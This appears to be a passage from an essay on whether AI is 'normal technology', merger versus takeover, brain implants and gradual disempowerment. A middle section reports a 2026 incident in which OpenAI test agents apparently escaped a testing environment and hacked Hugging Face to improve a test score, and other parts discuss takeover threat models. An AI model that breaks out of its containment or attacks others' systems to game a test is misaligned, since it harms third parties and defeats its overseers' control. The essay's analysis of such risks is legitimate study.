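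The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build much of their case on that last point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a new species. They use "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. In their view, a system's power matters, not its intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one’s environment". In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains a diagram in which they separate the two. People who fear superintelligence treat more capability as more power, so they look for ways to control the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think laws, incentives and institutions can keep capability from turning into power.

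The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, because the best chess engine has no power and a brilliant prisoner has less than the guard. It also broadens Lanier's point about actuators to cover passwords, bank accounts and legal authority as well as drones.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, objects to the claim that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare. It cites a 2017 joke paper that uses similar reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human, although a jumbo jet plainly is. This is a good answer to the point about definitions, but it doesn't answer the point about power, because a pilot controls where the jumbo jet goes.

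The group's objection about adoption is more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly, and they cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how fast it spreads. The group agrees that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but says that 76 percent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In most cases no hospital board had to approve this. If the group is right, institutions have less control over how capability turns into power than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires, though a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the decision.

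That could change. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI, a role electricity never had. A company run this way would have handed over power without resistance, which is closer to a gradual loss of control than to a takeover. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, AI may not resemble earlier technologies. This is correct, and it applies to the description and the prediction more than to the recommendation, since one might want strong institutions precisely because AI is strange.

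Some skills also lead to power more directly than others. Being superhuman at chess only helps a machine win chess games. But a machine that is very good at persuading people can talk them into giving it access, and one that is very good at breaking into computers can get access without permission.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped an internal testing environment and hacked the company on their own initiative, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). Both firms called the event unprecedented (*Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, ITPro, 2026). OpenAI said, in Mugglehead's summary, that the researchers had loosened some safety restrictions to make the test realistic, and that an agent concluded Hugging Face had information that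 would help it do better on the test.

Cal Newport blames the researchers' recklessness. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he points out that software developers use millions of agents of this general kind with few problems. He thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and he expects more "cyber mayhem" from the labs but no catastrophe. On this reading, the companies can fix the problem by following ordinary safety practices.

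On the other reading, the incident was a small example of agents capably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The agents were good at breaking into computers, and they attacked Hugging Face to get a better result on a test, though nobody had asked them to. Taking someone else's information helped them pursue that goal and brought them into conflict with the owners. Nothing in OpenAI's account requires the agents to have felt anything or wanted power for its own sake.

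Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Newport's reading is mainly about what the system permitted, so it can be true alongside a reading about what the models did. A much weaker model would have done little harm in the same loose setup, and a strict enough setup might have contained the same models. But these agents did damage because they were good at what they were doing. That makes them different from the experimental self-driving cars on a highway that Newport compares them to, since a car that crashes has failed at driving.

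The incident was far from a takeover. The agents broke into one company's systems, and people found out and intervened. The incident is much stronger evidence for the claims about capability and useful subgoals than for the claim that machines would win a conflict with people. Outsiders also had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own account at first, so Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called on the company to share far more details.

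The two readings lead to different expectations about what happens outside laboratories. If recklessness is the main cause, such incidents should happen mostly in tests where researchers have removed the usual restrictions, and better practices should end them. If the main cause is capable systems pursuing goals slightly different from the ones people meant, similar incidents should also occur in ordinary use, when a customer gives a strong agent a target and broad access, then stops watching.

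## Are merger and takeover the only two outcomes?

Some people who expect machines to surpass us think the only alternative to takeover is merger, in which people and AI become so closely connected that the two act as one. If they are right, anyone who fears takeover should want brain implants as soon as possible.

### Where the pairing comes from

Ray Kurzweil has predicted a merger for decades. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected tiny machines in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers, and he thought non-biological intelligence would far exceed ours by 2045. He counts the resulting beings as human, so he wasn't offering merger as an escape from takeover. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants people to inhale nanoparticles, which a headset with magnetic coils would control inside the brain. IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray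 Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* quotes him as saying, "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain." The headset on display was a non-working mock-up.

Elon Musk presents merger as a defense against much more intelligent AI, which he has said might leave people as something like house cats. He thinks we have already half merged with our phones but send them information far too slowly because we type with our thumbs. Neuralink, which he co-founded in 2016, is supposed to speed up the connection so that people can keep pace.

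Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the choice most plainly in *The Merge* (2017). He guessed that people would either merge successfully with AI or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.) He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge was probably humanity's best case. He wrote that it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

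Altman assumed that superhuman AI is certain to arrive unless we destroy ourselves first, because scientists eventually achieve whatever physics allows. He also assumed that the AI will want to be dominant. The usual argument for takeover supports this second assumption only for machines with ambitious goals and a good chance of succeeding if they try to take over.

He hasn't always treated merger and takeover as the only outcomes. In June 2025, he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. But The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and not "entities to replace them". If AI remained a tool, the outcome would be neither a merger nor a takeover.

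### What the companies have built

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a 2026 cover story for *LIFE*. A surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Software reads signals from neurons near the electrodes and moves a cursor where he wants it.

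Musk announced at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" and fully automated surgery in 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Neuralink plans 'high-volume' brain implant production by 2026, Musk says* (2026). The number of patients has grown more slowly than that suggests. Neuralink had 21 in late January, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), and more than 30 on November 25, by the company's own count quoted in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). That day Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, whose results a company can use to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman (2026) cautions in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human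 Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant.

Merge Labs, which Altman backs, is at an earlier stage. OpenAI invested in it in January 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a report that the company raised $252 million in that round. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) notes that Merge hasn't said what medical or commercial uses it plans. Two of its founders came from a nonprofit that reads brain activity with ultrasound. The sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and show blood flow, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. This can avoid the need for electrodes in the brain, but blood flow takes a second or more to respond, so the method seems an unpromising way to make the connection faster.

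Infobae reports that only about a hundred people have received an implanted brain–computer interface in a clinical trial. They are patients hoping to recover lost abilities, so their experience is weak evidence of whether an implant would help a healthy person keep up with AI.

### Implants, uploads and notebooks

A person with an implant still thinks with their own brain. Uploading would replace the brain by scanning it in enough detail to run a copy as software. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and researchers are still far from being able to turn a wiring map into a running mind. Even if a copy were perfect, it would be unclear whether it was the same person or had any conscious experience.

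Long before chatbots worked well, philosophers had an argument for counting something like Altman's chatbot friend as merger, even though it needs no surgery. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. They didn't think this was true of every object people use. They thought it was true of Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without checking.

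If Clark and Chalmers are right that objects can be part of a mind, someone who carries a chatbot everywhere and accepts whatever it tells her may already have merged with it, at least in part. Critics object that a mind can depend on an object that isn't part of it.

That wouldn't put her in control. Otto wrote his notebook himself, but the company behind a chatbot can change the model overnight. If somebody changed an address in Otto's notebook while he slept, he would trust it as much as ever and go to the wrong place. The automatic trust that makes the notebook part of his mind also gives anyone who can edit it power over him.

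### About ten bits a second

Musk's case for implants relies on the claim that people think much faster than they can type or talk. Researchers have tried to measure these speeds in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected rates for many human activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports that the rates for typing, movement, perception and memory are all around 10 bits per second. The rate includes only differences that change the result, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

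*Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain assembles speech, gives a higher figure of 35 to 40 bits per second for talking across languages. That figure ignores most of the context that lets a listener guess what comes next. Measured the same way as typing, ordinary speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits per second.

These rates don't only reflect how slow fingers and tongues are, because Zheng and Meister also include feats of memory. One champion memorized a shuffled deck of cards in just under 13 seconds, hardly using his hands. A deck can be in 52! different orders, or about 2²²⁶, so he took in roughly 226 bits at about 18 bits per second.

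Engineers usually rate a brain-controlled cursor by having the user pick out one target after another from a grid of N squares:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong selections) / seconds

On a grid of 900 squares, a user who makes one correct selection every second and no mistakes scores about 9.8 bits per second. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32, up from 10.39. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, warns that this is the company's own figure and that results from different laboratories aren't comparable. Neuralink also said the record beat most able-bodied people, but ETV Bharat reports that nobody has independently checked this comparison. According to Tesla Mag, the company says an ordinary person with a mouse scores 8 to 10.

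Written text comes out more slowly. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one participant in an academic trial typed up to 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, with errors in 1.6 percent of words. That is less than 2 bits per second by the typist's measure. The interface can transform the life of someone who can't move or speak, but a person with working hands would type more slowly with it.

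Paradromics (2026), another implant company, reports much higher rates, about 200 and 230 bits per second in two sheep. These rates measure how much the implant's readings reveal about sounds the researchers played to the sheep, not how fast the sheep could send messages. So an implant can carry far more than 10 bits per second, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that people's ability to decide what to do next may not grow with the number of electrodes.

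Musk could answer that these tasks leave out whatever is hard to put into words or moves, such as a mental picture, and that an implant might one day transmit it directly. That is possible, but the implant would have to increase the rate enormously. The OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem collectively wrote more than 400,000 words and word fragments a second, which nobody could follow at 10 bits per second, or even at 1,000.

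### When people are the slow part

Neuralink has already combined its implant with an AI agent. In October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant who had lost his speech. They built a prototype that responds when he thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, then carries out the task on his computer by itself. This gives him back some independence. But the implant only makes it easier for him to give the order. After that, he is in the same position as anyone else who leaves an agent to work alone.

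If he wanted to do part of each task himself, he would slow the agent down. Amdahl's law, which limits how much fast thinking can speed up research, also applies to a partnership between people and machines. Suppose people must do 20 percent of the work on a project, measured by how long it took when they did everything, and machines do the other 80 percent s times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

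1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

With machines ten times faster than people, the overall speedup is about 3.6 times, and with machines a hundred times faster it is about 4.8. Even if the machines needed no time at all, it would be 1/0.2, or 5. A project that once took 100 days would still take 20, and the machines would be idle for nearly all of that time while people worked.

If people do 20 percent of the work, an implant that doubled their speed would raise the limit on the overall speedup from 5 times to 10. A competitor who cut the human share to 2 percent could raise it to 50 times without implants. The faster the machines get, the more a company gains by leaving people out, so competition works against the partnership that merger is supposed to preserve.

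Keeping people involved slows a firm down, but they may catch mistakes. Suppose such a firm finishes five projects, all successful, in the time its rival finishes 50. Each success earns $1 million, and 1 percent of the rival's projects fail. The rival still earns more unless a failure costs it more than $89 million. A failure at a nuclear power plant might cost that much, but most failures in office work wouldn't. A firm will also ignore any part of the cost that falls on other people, unless the law makes it pay.

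In chess, people and computers have played as teams. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that weak players with machines and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone.

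People often used this to argue that people and AI would always do best together, but engines kept improving. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to use engines, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, which leaves a human partner very little to add. Chess is an unusually bad case for people because its rules never change and everyone agrees on what winning means. Running a city, by contrast, requires somebody to decide what to aim for, and people would have a reason to keep that job even if a machine did it faster.

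Uploading would remove the delay, since a copy could run as fast as the hardware allowed. Chalmers thought, in his 2010 paper on the singularity, that people who wanted to match machines would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Even then, a copied human mind would have to compete with programs designed for each job, and its owner would have the same commercial reason to edit it or leave it out.

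### Outcomes the pairing leaves out

In the same paper, Chalmers listed four possibilities for people who live alongside much more intelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Altman's takeover and merger roughly correspond to extinction and integration. People might also live apart from the machines, or beside them with a lower standing, as chess players do. Chess players are doing quite well because human tournaments ban engines and the public still wants to watch people play.

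Chalmers assumed that the machines exist, but people might never build them. Altman's claim that science eventually does whatever physics allows is hard to reconcile with human cloning. Researchers cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, but no one has confirmed a case of a cloned person. AI offers far more money and military power than cloning, so a ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill would be much harder to maintain. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits would take an unprecedented amount of government surveillance and coercion. It predicts that we will accept the risks of AI instead, and that people will need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world. The surveillance is a serious drawback, but it doesn't make a ban impossible, and a delay of a few decades would matter a great deal to the people alive during that time.

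People might also build very capable AI and keep it as a tool, as Dennett wanted. But a tool does nothing until someone directs it, and the delay costs money. A company that lets its system act alone will often beat one that doesn't, so keeping AI as a tool probably depends on rules that bind all competitors.

People could also lose control gradually, without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Losses in one area also speed up losses in another, because companies that earn their money from AI can use that money to influence the law. None of this requires a machine to seek power, and people may never object, since each manager who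 hands a decision to an AI may be right that it will decide better.

Some oil states work a bit like this. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little from its taxpayers and can ignore them. Norway has a great deal of oil and a government that still answers to voters, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. That suggests institutions can survive when people lose their economic importance, provided the institutions are already strong. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that strong institutions would be enough if AI also did most of the governing, arguing and reporting that democracy relies on. Data dignity wouldn't help much either, because it gives people bargaining power only while companies still need their work.

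The owners of the machines could also use obedient AI to rule everyone else. Better methods for controlling AI would prevent an AI takeover but make this outcome easier. Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse an order, but obedient machines would carry it out. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days.

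### When a merger is also a takeover

Altman's essay contains good evidence that merger and takeover can happen together. To show that the merge had already begun, he wrote that our phones control us, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. In these examples, people lose control because they are so closely connected to machines.

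Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* goes further and argues that even Altman's good outcome, merger, would mean the end of our species. That depends on whether merged beings count as human, as Kurzweil thinks they do. Whether anyone could refuse to merge matters more than what we call those who do. If merged people got all the good jobs, the others would have to choose between surgery and poverty, and if only a few could afford to merge, they might rule the rest.

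Takeover means losing control against one's will, so a device that can affect the will itself raises a further problem. Neuralink's present implant reads from the brain, but Subsense wants its particles to stimulate neurons too. Suppose an AI makes 99 of a woman's 100 decisions each day, and the device makes all of them feel like her own. She has merged with the AI and doesn't object to anything, but it would be odd to conclude that she is in control. Russell worries that changing people's wishes might be easier for a machine than satisfying them, and this worry applies most to a merged person.

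How closely a person is connected to a machine is therefore a poor guide to which of them is in charge. Better guides are whether the person can overrule the machine, and whether she can disconnect from it and still earn a living. Arbaugh, who has a brain implant, could overrule a machine with his cursor, while an office worker with no implant can't overrule her AI agents if she never has time to read what they write.

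### Are societies already superintelligent?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research who has written with Lanier, rejects the picture of superintelligence behind both outcomes. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk he gave at Harvard in November 2025. He said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, since corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things that no person can do alone. He sees AI as another way to map and extend the relationships between people.

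Weyl thinks AI systems that engineers build apart from people are dangerous, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and not useful, because they don't fit into the way people work. He prefers the model of Japanese factories after the Second World War, where managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process and the workers used it to improve their own part. His political example is Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that sorts opinions into clusters and shows what seemingly opposed groups have in common.

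His view usefully adds a third outcome, in which AI makes groups of people more capable without anyone merging with it. It also gives a reason to expect trouble, since corporations and states have often harmed the people they were supposed to serve.

But the older superintelligences are made of people, and this limits them in ways that needn't apply to machines. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. A crowd can divide up the design of an airliner much more easily than a single hard train of thought. A corporation also can't act faster than its members can read and decide, and it stops working if they all leave. People have relied on these limits to survive their own institutions. A group of AI agents can work day and night without asking anyone, so our experience with corporations doesn't show that we could live with such a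 group.

Weyl could reply that this is why AI shouldn't be separate from people. That seems like sound advice, but his claim that separate systems aren't useful is harder to accept, because OpenAI's agents reached the Navier–Stokes result with fairly little help. If such systems were useless, competition would get rid of them, and nobody would need to argue for keeping people involved.

### Lanier on the two endings

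In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier described a pair of outcomes very close to these. He wrote that in the singularity, people would either die in the flesh and live on as conscious uploads, or be wiped out in an instant as a new super-consciousness took over the Earth. He compared the singularity to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven, and remarked that the living can never verify either event.

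The remark works well against uploading. A copy of a dead man could insist that it was still him, and his family would have no way to check whether it experienced anything. The remark works less well against takeover, because people could watch a slow takeover happen and would have some evidence of the danger beforehand.

Lanier's disagreement with Kurzweil also applies to uploading. Kurzweil thinks a person is essentially a pattern of information, so copying the pattern preserves the person. Lanier rejected that belief in 2000. Both men think experience is real, but Kurzweil can still expect it to survive copying.

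Lanier's view of today's implants can only be inferred. If AI is other people's work, as he holds, then nobody can merge with "the AI" as if it were a second being. A person with an implant would be connected to a company's computers and, through them, to the millions of people whose writing trained the model. Lanier would presumably want to know who owned the computers and whether the company was paid to influence what its customers thought. The same questions apply to Altman's chatbot friend, which already has far more users than any implant. Lanier wrote about AI lovers in a 2025 *New Yorker* essay, "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You".
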